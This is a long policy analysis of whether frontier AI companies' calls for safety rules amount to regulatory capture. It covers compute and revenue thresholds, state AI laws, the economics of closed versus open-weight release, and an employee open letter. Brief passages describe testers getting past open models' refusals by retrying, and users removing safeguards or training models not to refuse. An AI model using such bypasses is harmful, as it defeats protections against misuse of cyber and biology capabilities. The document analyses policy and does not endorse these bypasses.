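Yandle thought regulators like simple, uniform rules because such rules are easy to enforce and leave less room for mistakes. A computing threshold is a rule of this kind. It determines which companies have to comply, so moving it can raise a rival's costs without changing the duties.

The effect of a threshold can also change while the threshold itself stays the same. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that today's frontier soon becomes ordinary, so a fixed threshold will come to cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply. Ball, who has since joined OpenAI, also describes a trend in the other direction. Algorithms were becoming about 400% more efficient each year, so developers could reach the same capability with less computing. Ball adds that several thresholds would have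 missed the first "reasoning" models, which were plainly at the frontier, because legislators wrote those thresholds before that training method existed. For these reasons, Ball would regulate whole companies instead of individual models.

The dispute over Anthropic's draft bill was partly about this line. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, wrote in a post that the draft "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He thought some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. On 30 November he criticised the 10^25 FLOP cutoff again, putting it about 100 times below the leading models (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026).

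This is a good objection to a computing threshold used alone. Anthropic's June framework, however, pairs the threshold with a financial test that would exempt small companies. If the final bill keeps this test, it will cover far fewer companies than Sacks fears, although a successful startup could still grow large enough to be covered.

In California, a public body reviews the state's definitions. Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update them to keep up with the frontier. It has to consider the views of academics, industry and open-source developers, and aim for tests that outsiders can verify. The legislature then decides whether to make the changes. Under the plans for FARO and SAFA, by contrast, an industry-funded body could decide which models need checking.

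### A certificate that others come to expect

A voluntary standard can also put rivals at a disadvantage. In Ball's proposal, the government would authorise private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Joining would be optional, but developers that joined would be protected from lawsuits over harm done by customers who misuse their models.

A company without the certificate would still face those lawsuits. Insurers might charge it more, and large customers might refuse to buy from it. A court might treat the certified practices as what any careful developer does, and count their absence as a sign of negligence. If all this happened, the certificate would work much like a licence, and the body that set its terms would strongly influence who could compete. Ball expects the leading firms' practices to become a benchmark for the rest of the industry in any case.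 R Street reports that many insurers have begun to offer or develop products for AI risks, which gives them a reason to look for such a benchmark.

Whether a certificate shuts developers out depends on its price and terms. Ball proposes authorising several competing certifiers, so that a developer could switch if one was too expensive or too rigid. But Ball notes that open-weight developers often cannot monitor their users, so many could not get a certificate that required monitoring, whatever its price.

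### Who pays under existing laws

California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

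Frontier developers below the revenue threshold have light duties. They must publish basic facts about a model when they release it, such as its release date, languages, intended uses and any restrictions. They must also report serious safety incidents and not mislead the public about catastrophic risks. Only large developers have to publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments, and report regularly to the state on the risks of models they use internally. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that about five to eight companies fall under the law, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

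The legislature deliberately spared smaller companies. A California Assembly analysis shows that, in response to opposition, legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. These changes moved the law from the first row of the worked example's table toward the fourth, where the sponsor pays and the small rival does not.

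But complying is not much of a burden for the sponsor either. According to the law's own text, the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, and they can use an existing system card or model card as the required report. A California Legislature analysis puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. With so little checking, the law does little to hold back competitors and may also do little to protect the public.

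New York's RAISE Act will use the same two thresholds from 1 January 2027, when its amendments take effect. The earlier version defined large developers by computing alone, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one.

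In other respects New York is stricter. The law firm DWT, in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), explains that developers have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California, and that a new state office can write further rules. Large developers must each pay a proportional share of the office's running costs, while smaller ones pay nothing. Companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models do not count as frontier developers under the law.

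The European Union's AI Act gives less protection to a small company with a big model. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and it imposes extra duties on the developer regardless of revenue. Open-weight developers are exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties unless their model is classed as a systemic risk.

Most startups therefore pay nothing under the American laws. The companies most exposed to higher costs are challengers that have just passed $500 million in revenue and do not yet have a safety framework. Open-weight developers above the thresholds have the same duties as everyone else, and SB 53 does not require them to be able to withdraw a model. Costs would rise if California made demanding choices in implementing the law. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026),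 the state still has to decide which companies to cover and how detailed their frameworks must be.

### Compliance costs and the price of computing

R Street argues that smaller firms will bear a disproportionate share of compliance costs, but it gives no figures. If the full set of duties cost a hypothetical $10 million a year, a company at the $500 million revenue threshold would spend 2% of its revenue on compliance. For a company that met the alternative test in Anthropic's framework by spending $1 billion a year on AI research, the cost would equal 1% of its research budget.

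The same cost would be a much larger burden for a cheaper model. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) cites a figure of about $25 million for the value of the chips Meta used to train LLaMA-65B in 2023. An extra $10 million would have been a serious expense for a project of that size. But the model was far below the 10^26 threshold, so a startup that trained a similar one today would owe nothing under SB 53. The companies that reach the threshold have much larger budgets.

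The main reply to the theory is that the price of computing already keeps most companies away from the frontier, so a rule would exclude few others. Narechania and Sitaraman trace the industry's concentration to its technology. When they wrote, Nvidia had 80 to 95% of the market for AI graphics chips, one Taiwanese company made most of the advanced ones, and three firms dominated cloud computing. Google had built a supercomputer with 26,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At the 2022 price of $40,000 each, the chips alone would have cost about $1 billion. Paperwork costing $10 million will not usually deter a company that can raise that much.

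R Street sees a more open market, noting that leadership has passed back and forth among five or six companies, with about ten more close behind, and that prices for models of equal quality have fallen by about 80% since 2023. It sees this competitive pressure as the companies' main motive for seeking regulation. If R Street is right, incumbents have more to gain from a barrier than the reply assumes. They would still need a barrier high enough to stop well-funded competitors, and complying with the American transparency laws costs too little to do that.

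Some of the proposed rules would cost more. For example, if the review of up to 30 days in Hassabis's plan became a compulsory wait, each company would lose up to a month of sales from its new model. The market leaders would lose the most in dollars because they sell the most. But a challenger with a single product and little cash might find the month harder to survive, especially if its lead over the incumbents was likely to last only a few months.

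## Do companies have commercial reasons to prefer gated release?

Companies have commercial reasons to prefer gated release, and these would hold even if no model were dangerous. A developer that keeps its weights private can charge for every use of the model, while one that publishes them has to compete with anyone who has the servers to run it. The strictest form of gated release, which limits access to approved users, makes less commercial sense because it turns away customers who would have paid.

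### What a developer earns by keeping its weights private

Developers usually charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the prices of the company's most capable model for cybersecurity and biology, which it sells only to vetted organisations. These customers pay $8 per million tokens they send and $40 per million the model produces. A fast mode costs twice as much. If the weights were public, a competing host could offer the same speed at a smaller premium.

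The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a policy proposal published in October, points out that anyone with servers, from Amazon and Microsoft to specialists such as Together AI and Fireworks, can sell access to open-weight models. Competition among these hosts pushes the price toward the cost of running the models, which leaves little to pay for training them.

Keeping weights private also gives some protection against distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. In July Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling an Anthropic model to train its open-weight model Kimi K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). A developer that hosts its own model cannot rule out distillation,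 because a copier needs only the outputs, but it can look for suspicious accounts and close them. Selling only to a few known partners makes copying harder still.

A developer that is short of computing power can ration it by limiting access. WaveSpeed, an AI vendor, cites a leaked Anthropic draft that described Mythos as very expensive to run, and reports that Anthropic wanted to make it much more efficient before any general release. LLM Reference's *Claude Mythos Preview* lists the first version at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, about three times the current price. If Anthropic lacked the chips to serve the public in April, it gave up fewer sales than it seemed to by admitting only selected partners.

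The developer can also use a new model for its own research before competitors can rent it. A company that plans to publish its weights can do this too by delaying release, but its advantage ends on release, whereas a company that hosts its model can keep limiting what customers do with it. In June Anthropic faced a backlash because its model Fable 5 silently downgraded some requests. Fortune (2026) reported that the company justified this partly on national security grounds, such as not wanting Claude to help foreign adversaries optimise their chips. The company said the restrictions left "the vast majority of coding and ML [machine learning] work" unaffected. Limits on machine-learning work could protect an American lead over China, but they could also slow a commercial rival.

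### How an open model limits the price of a closed one

Nobody pays for the weights of an open model, but users still pay for the computing. Let *v* be what a task is worth to a customer when the closed model does it, *u* what it is worth when the open model does it, and *c* the price of running the open model. The customer will choose the closed model only if its price *p* leaves them at least as well off:

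v − p ≥ u − c, so p ≤ c + (v − u).

The closed developer can therefore charge the cost of running the open model plus whatever its own model's better work is worth.

Suppose a task done by the closed model is worth $9, and the same task done by the open model is worth 50 cents less for each month it trails the closed one. Either model costs $1 per task to run. The table shows the most the closed developer can charge, assuming it has no other competitors.

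| Open model trails by | Value of its work | Highest price for the closed model | Closed developer's margin per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No open model available | – | $9.00 | $8.00 |
| 10 months | $4.00 | $6.00 | $5.00 |
| 7 months | $5.50 | $4.50 | $3.50 |
| 4 months | $7.00 | $3.00 | $2.00 |
| 0 months | $9.00 | $1.00 | $0 |

The closed developer has to pay for training out of its margin. When the gap narrows from seven months to four, its price falls by a third. If a rule then removed the open model from the market, the developer could charge $9 instead of $3, and the customer would lose the $6 benefit from competition.

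The gain would be smaller if the developer also had a closed competitor. By the same formula, a closed model only one month behind would hold the price to $1.50 if its owner sold it at cost. But that owner has to recover its training costs, so it is unlikely to sell at cost for long. Hosts of open models can keep doing so because they never paid for the training. Excluding open models is therefore worth most to closed developers that do not compete hard with one another on price.

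Actual prices are less tightly linked than in the example. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, compared the costs of pairs of models on cybersecurity tasks that both models solved every time. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. A customer with only such tasks would have no reason to pay for Opus. Many customers evidently pay anyway, perhaps because they also have harder tasks or because they distrust Chinese models. The Manhattan Institute cites tests in which attackers could hijack Chinese models far more easily than American ones.

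Open models put pressure on the leading companies. Kimi K3 approached the performance of the American frontier "at a fraction of the cost", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The price of Mythos fell by 68% between the first version and the current one, though cheaper computing could explain the drop as well as competition could.

### What restricted access costs the developer

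Anthropic announced Mythos in April and at first gave access to about 50 partners through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing security flaws. It added about 150 organisations at the beginning of June (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A week later it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public and gave vetted partners the less restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic therefore went about two months without selling its strongest model to the general public.

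Fortune (2026) noted that the public release came just over a week after Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public. A company preparing to sell shares has a reason to want more revenue. That motive fits the timing, but so does Anthropic's own explanation, which is that it developed the Fable models with safeguards that block or limit work in risky areas so that it could offer Mythos-level abilities more widely.

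Restrictions can also put off the customers who do get access. By default, users of Mythos models must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days so it can check for misuse. That is a serious drawback for a bank or hospital that wants no outside copy of its data. Anthropic is preparing a system that would run the checks inside the customer's infrastructure.

A developer's power to withdraw a model puts its customers and its own revenue at risk. In June, Anthropic cut access to its newest models under a US national-security order, The Times of Israel reported in *Anthropic says it cut access to powerful AI models*. There had been speculation about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but Anthropic objected that a narrow weakness did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It later restored Mythos 5 to some US organisations with the government's approval. Nobody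 could have carried out such an order on an open-weight model, which gives customers a reason to prefer one.

Restricted access also gives rivals time to catch up. On 28 October the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first among all models, but Google was offering it only to selected users and passing up general sales. Within weeks Anthropic put Fable 5.2 on general sale. In Anthropic's comparison, Fable 5.2 leads on six of the seven benchmarks with scores for both models. The comparison comes from a competitor and includes no cybersecurity score for Carbon, so it cannot show whether Google had a safety reason for the restriction.

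In the pricing example, a developer that finishes its model seven months ahead of the open one and waits three months before selling it will start at $3 instead of $4.50, unless it improves the model in the meantime. It also loses three months of sales.

Anthropic accepted a cost of this kind when it paused general releases on 30 November, though it kept selling its existing models. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend.

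*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. One day's trading is weak evidence that the pause was profitable, but it suggests investors did not expect the pause to hurt the company much.

Restraint can also bring commercial benefits. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's hires joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or large parts of its lead, for its mission. He does not quantify the losses in that passage, and he is not a neutral source. Still, if caution helps to recruit scarce researchers, a company may benefit from gated release even when it loses sales.

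### Conditions that open weights cannot meet

Amodei wrote in his June essay that governments should be able to have dangerous releases "blocked or reversed", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The wording applies to every developer, but nobody can reverse an open release.

A duty to monitor use has the same effect. Most rules that raise rivals' costs let the rival choose to pay or leave the market, but this one would require an open-weight developer to stop releasing its weights.

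The table applies this reasoning to five possible conditions for release.

| Condition | Hosted service | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Can comply | Can comply |
| Test for dangerous abilities before release | Can comply | Can comply |
| Show that the risk is acceptable with safeguards in place | Can comply if the safeguards work | Can comply only if the model is safe once users remove the safeguards |
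| Monitor use and close abusive accounts | Can comply | Cannot comply |
| Be able to withdraw the model | Can comply | Cannot comply |

The third condition can exclude an open model for good reason. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so a tester who examines Fable as a hosted service is also examining its safeguards. If Anthropic published Fable's weights, users could switch off any external filter and train the model not to refuse, so the tester would have to judge something much closer to Mythos. The hosted and open releases would get different results under the same rule because they pose different dangers.

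That argument does not justify applying the last two conditions to every frontier model. Suppose testers found that an open-weight model could not give meaningful help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, even after they had removed its safeguards. A general duty to be able to withdraw models would still block its release, which would protect closed developers from a cheap competitor and do little for public safety. A narrower rule could limit the monitoring and withdrawal requirements to models that fail a test for dangerous abilities.

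Amodei's stated position is closer to the narrower rule. In a July post for Anthropic, he called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and wrote that testing should determine whether open models are more dangerous. He also mentioned research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training, which might make open weights safer. If such methods worked well enough, an open model could meet the third condition.

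### The safety case for keeping control

Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and nobody can undo its release, so even a developer with no commercial interest has a reason to keep a dangerous model's weights private. In AISI's July study, the safeguards on open models hardly hindered the testers even when left in place. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by retrying a few times.

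To find out how soon dangerous abilities reach the public, AISI gave models 70 short cybersecurity tasks at four levels of difficulty, with five attempts per task. The open model GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also tested the models on a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI concluded that leading open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

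The estimate covers only cybersecurity, and the simulated networks had no active defenders. AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models, because it did not tune them for the tests. It also warns against assuming that open developers will match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April. AISI had not yet tested Kimi K3 when it published the study.

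Defenders can use those months to prepare. Anthropic reports that the first Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws with Mythos Preview before the wider public had access to a model of that class. Someone still has to fix each flaw and customers have to install the fix, but an open release in April would have given attackers the same tool on the same day as defenders. This is good evidence for a temporary restriction, whatever Anthropic's motives.

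Amodei expects the problem to be worse in biology. Someone with a capable enough model might quickly produce a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even if all went well. A few months' warning would be far too short. Nobody has shown that current models can do this, and Amodei presents it as something to test for before release.

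A longer lag gives defenders more time to prepare and lets a closed developer charge a premium for longer. A company could therefore support the same measures out of fear, greed, or both.

### The open-weight letter

In July 2026, Kimi K3 had just been released and the Trump administration was considering action against Chinese models. On 24 July, a group of companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), that asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it, including OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX.

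The signatories argue that open models lower costs, increase competition and free customers from depending on a single supplier. They accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they think defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outside researchers can find weaknesses the developer has missed. They add that closed models can also fail or be breached, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They also defend distillation as a normal technique, and want targeted legal measures against its unlawful use.

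The claim about defenders is hard to assess. Glasswing shows that selected defenders can make great use of a strong model without a public release, but it excludes the thousands of smaller organisations that also have systems to protect.

Many signatories of the open-weights letter had a commercial interest of their own. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* observed that none of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs a model, and cloud companies can earn money by hosting models that others paid to train, so free models make their products more valuable.

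OpenAI and Google signed the letter over the following weekend, although both mostly sell closed models. Two days before the letter appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that OpenAI was warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open weights, but a company spokesperson said that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness". Signing did not commit OpenAI or Google to publish anything, so their signatures are weak evidence of how they would respond to a rule that hurt their open competitors.

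Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign the letter, which left it alone in defending a business model all three companies depend on, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). In his July post, Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and did not want one. He called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good". He agreed with much of the letter but doubted that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers.

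Amodei argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese open models would not affect the people most likely to misuse them. He wrote that a ban "would protect US AI companies from competition", but that this had never been his goal. Such a ban would let the closed developer in the pricing example triple its price, so his opposition counts against the simplest commercial explanation. This is not conclusive, because he also supports export controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation and compulsory tests. These measures all have a security purpose, but they could also hinder the companies behind cheap Chinese models.

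*AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) bases its case partly on timing, because the large American companies are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models erode their commercial advantage. The two did coincide, but cyber capability also rose sharply in the same months, according to independent measurements by AISI. Amodei had also set out his main concerns in January, well before Kimi K3 appeared.

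### Evidence that would separate the motives

How developers treat their older models helps show whether they have commercial reasons to keep weights private. Keeping an older model's weights private does much less for safety once open models can do the same dangerous things. By June, open models had roughly matched Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on AISI's short cybersecurity tasks. If companies kept weights private only because of cyber risk, they should by now be willing to publish models of that generation. The Manhattan Institute finds that the leading labs do not open even their older models, and attributes this partly to fear of distillation. This points to a commercial motive, although an older model might still be dangerous in biology, which AISI's comparison does not cover.

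Restrictions to approved users need a different test, because the developer loses sales every day and loses more once customers can buy an equally capable model elsewhere. A profit-seeking company with enough computing power should therefore lift the restriction soon after a rival catches up. If it doesn't, commercial motives are a poor explanation for the restriction. If it lifts the restriction as soon as it has more chips, without better safeguards, the original reason was probably a shortage of computing power. With Mythos, the safeguards improved and the price fell within the same few months, so outsiders cannot easily tell which mattered more.

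The uses that a gate blocks also matter. Anthropic's division between Fable and Mythos mostly matches where the danger lies, since the safeguards concentrate on cybersecurity and biology, and vetted researchers in those fields can apply for fuller access. Restrictions on help with building competing AI models would be harder to explain by danger, unless they applied only to foreign adversaries or to research that posed a specific danger.

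A company that fears a model should be careful with it internally as well, whereas one that wants a head start would keep the model from its customers and use it to build the next one. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) describes Anthropic's new rule that it must wait 14 days before using a model to help improve its successors. The wait gives up some of that head start, but two weeks is a small part of a lead of four to seven months, so it is only modest evidence of good faith. The six-week delay in training is a larger sacrifice.

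Anthropic's pause on general release, which it has tied to better filters against misuse, will provide another test of the two explanations. The commercial explanation will look more likely if the company resumes releases when a competitor launches a stronger model and cannot show that its filters have improved. Holding back while customers leave for that competitor would support the safety explanation.

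## Who makes the capture charge, and does the argument hold?

Competitors, government officials, researchers and some safety advocates accuse the large AI companies of shaping the safety debate to serve their own interests. Some suspect the companies of seeking strict rules to keep competitors out, but others suspect them of seeking weak rules that let them carry on as before.

### Four versions of the charge

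Aidan Gomez runs Cohere, a Canadian developer that competes with the American laboratories. In *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, an essay Cohere published on 13 September, he accused them of using fear "under the pretext of protecting the public". He says they want competition law relaxed for themselves and the right to set standards for everyone else, which he calls a cartel. He agrees that AI needs guardrails and writes that cyberattacks are getting cheaper faster than defences are improving, but he disagrees with the laboratories about who should write the rules.

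In October 2025, David Sacks, the Trump White House's "AI czar", wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also blamed the company for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was hurting startups. Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder whose post had prompted the attack, called it "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

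Sacks left that job in March 2026 but still co-chairs the president's council of science advisers. In September he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wished, but to stop asking for an antitrust waiver or an approval regime in return, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). He thinks market pressure and legal liability for harm from their products already discipline the companies. When Amodei outlined legislation in November, Sacks called that regulatory capture too, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

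Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, is more concerned that talk of existential risk pushes aside dangers that exist today. In ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, she pointed out that military AI systems already help to kill people. The report also lists mass surveillance, hacking incidents and the environmental impact of data centres among the subjects that companies would rather avoid.

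Some of the people most worried about AI, including the safety advocates who objected to Anthropic's draft bill in October, think company influence keeps the rules weak. The writer SE Gyges makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's plan to give desks to evaluators from METR. In a passage quoted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), Gyges argues that METR is understaffed, is not truly independent, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, so the plan "looks like an attempt to evade oversight". Companies may not have to lobby hard for weak rules. An article in the Irish Examiner, *Big Tech shouldn’t be writing the rules for AI*, argues that governments already hesitate to impose rules that might drive AI companies away.

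| Who makes the charge | The companies' supposed aim | Policies they should then favour | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gomez | To decide who can compete | Strict rules that reach smaller and open-weight developers | Support for exemptions that spare such developers |
| Sacks | To win favourable federal rules through fear | An approval process that replaces lawsuits, and an antitrust waiver | Support for rules that leave them open to lawsuits |
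| Shoker | To keep attention off present harms | Rules on catastrophic risk only | Support for binding rules on surveillance or military use |
| Safety advocates | To keep building without interference | Voluntary or loosely enforced rules | Support for costly duties that outsiders enforce |

Gomez and the safety advocates expect companies to seek opposite policies. If a company campaigns for a law strict enough to stop its own releases, the advocates are wrong about it, though Gomez may still be right. If it works to soften the law, Gomez is wrong about it, though the advocates may be right. A critic who says that strict proposals are meant to block competitors and mild ones to escape oversight is making an accusation that no evidence could disprove.

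Both could be right if the companies want a rule that requires little of them and a lot of everyone else. Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos, attributes roughly this aim to Amodei, writing that he wants the government to require the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Proposed duties that Anthropic does not yet meet would count against this reading. The September essay contained few, but the November outline has several, including a government power to block training and a much longer wait between models than the 14 days Anthropic has adopted voluntarily.

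The November essay also weakens a point made by the conservative commentator Erick Erickson. In The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), he noted that Amodei's September essay did not mention product liability. He argued that liability grows with what a product does and so would cost Anthropic money, while audits are a fixed cost that mainly hurts startups. In the November essay, Amodei wrote that complying with a federal law should not shield a careless company from lawsuits.

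Shoker's description of the companies' agenda is largely accurate. Anthropic's four risks and Google's proposed capability tests cover weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, but not surveillance or the lawful military use of AI. However, hacking by AI agents is a poor example of a neglected subject, because Amodei gave the attack on Hugging Face as one of his two reasons for slowing down. A narrow agenda also does not prove an intent to distract, since people who sincerely expect a catastrophe would concentrate on it too.

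### What a motive can and cannot show

In its simplest form, the argument from motive goes like this:

1. The large closed developers would profit from strict release rules.
2. They warn that AI is dangerous and ask for such rules.
3. A company that would profit from a warning gives it for the sake of the profit.
4. Therefore the danger is exaggerated, and the rules would harm the public.

The first premise is true of only some rules. Requiring developers to be able to withdraw a model would remove open competitors, whereas a reporting duty that exempts small companies would mostly cost the sponsor money. The second premise fairly describes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The third is too strong, because people can profit from a warning that they also believe. Even if all three were true, the conclusion would not follow, just as a smoke alarm company's profit from the fear of fire is not evidence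 of how often houses burn.

A motive does affect how much a warning is worth as evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, shows by how much:

odds after the warning = odds before × P(warning if the danger is serious) / P(warning if it is not).

Suppose a listener starts by thinking there is a 50% chance that the danger is serious. The table shows how far a warning from each of three kinds of speaker should move that belief. The probabilities are invented.

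| Speaker | Chance of a warning if the danger is serious | Chance of a warning if it is not | Listener's belief after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has nothing to gain or lose | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Profits from alarm | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| Loses from alarm | 40% | 5% | 89% |

A warning from someone who would have given it whether or not the danger was real is almost no evidence of danger, but it does not make the danger less likely. The listener's estimate returns to near 50%, and they have to look for evidence that does not depend on the speaker's word. Some exists for cyber risk, such as the UK government's tests of open and closed models. There is much less about losing control of future systems, so listeners who think about that risk depend more on the companies' testimony and have more reason to discount it.

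Gomez and Karpf have a better argument, which does not assume anyone is lying. Even if the danger is real, several rules might reduce it, and some would burden the leading companies less than others. A company that gets to choose will tend to pick a rule that suits it, perhaps without noticing, so it should not have the final say. Karpf believes that Amodei means what he writes, but still thinks it is a mistake to let the industry shape its own regulation. Andy Konwinski, who argues for open science, reaches a similar view in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026). He calls many laboratory leaders thoughtful and blames the concentration of power on their organisations' incentives.

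This argument justifies scrutinising proposals but does not show that any particular proposal is bad. Karpf does some of this scrutiny himself by asking who would pay the evaluators inside Anthropic, where he has seen entry-level jobs advertised at around $400,000 a year. If Anthropic's funders paid them that much, they would depend on the people they were checking. If they earned a fifth of that, he expects they would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. He notes that bank supervisors can do their work in a similar position only because the government requires their presence and can impose heavy fines.

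Karpf goes too far when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. In the same September essay, Amodei calls on governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company.

### Why not simply slow down?

Constantin quotes Sacks as saying that the simplest course for companies that fear their own products and do not want superintelligence is "to agree not to build it". He thinks they do not need a law because they lead the field.

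A company that stops alone, however, may only hand the lead to a less careful competitor. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this problem. To illustrate, suppose two companies each get 4 if both race, because an accident at either one would hurt both, and 6 if both slow down. If only one slows down, it gets 1 and the other gets 8. Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does (8 against 6, or 4 against 1), so both race and end up with 4. A rule that binds them both would leave each with 6.

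So a sincere company has good reason to ask for a rule. But price-fixing works the same way. Two sellers do better if both keep prices high, but each is tempted to undercut the other, so both would welcome someone to enforce the deal. Whether an agreement is a safety measure or a cartel depends on whether the extra 2 comes from fewer accidents or higher prices. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Someone who wants the plan to succeed would naturally say this to reassure competitors, but it also confirms that the leaders expect to stay in the lead.

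Sacks tells the companies to agree among themselves, but he also tells them to stop asking for the legal protection they say some forms of agreement would need.

### Scientists without a stake, and the companies' earlier warnings

The companies' defenders point first to scientists who have nothing to sell. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and Yoshua Bengio, an academic, shares his concern. That year both signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Other prominent researchers disagree, but Hinton and Bengio's concern is hard to explain as a sales tactic, and it counts against the claim that the companies invented the danger. It does not address Gomez's argument, since a scientist can fear AI and still oppose an industry-run standards body.

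The second reply is that the companies raised the alarm before they had a market to protect. Amodei dates his work on AI risks to 2016, years before Anthropic existed, and he argued for regulation before the US Senate in July 2023. Anthropic was then a young challenger, so a high barrier to entry could have kept it out. This is fairly good evidence that his concern does not come from Anthropic's present position. The reply is weaker for OpenAI, which was already the best-known company in the field when Altman asked the Senate for licensing in May 2023, and it hardly applies to Google. Someone with a sincere, long-held worry could also still make a self-interested proposal in 2026.

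### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter. It had 1,224 signatures a day later and 1,324 within the week (Willison, 2026). The full text appears in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories warn that automated AI research could outpace people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages companies and countries from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing such research, but they do not ask for a slowdown now.

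A count on the evening of publication compared the signatures with staff numbers from LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatures | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

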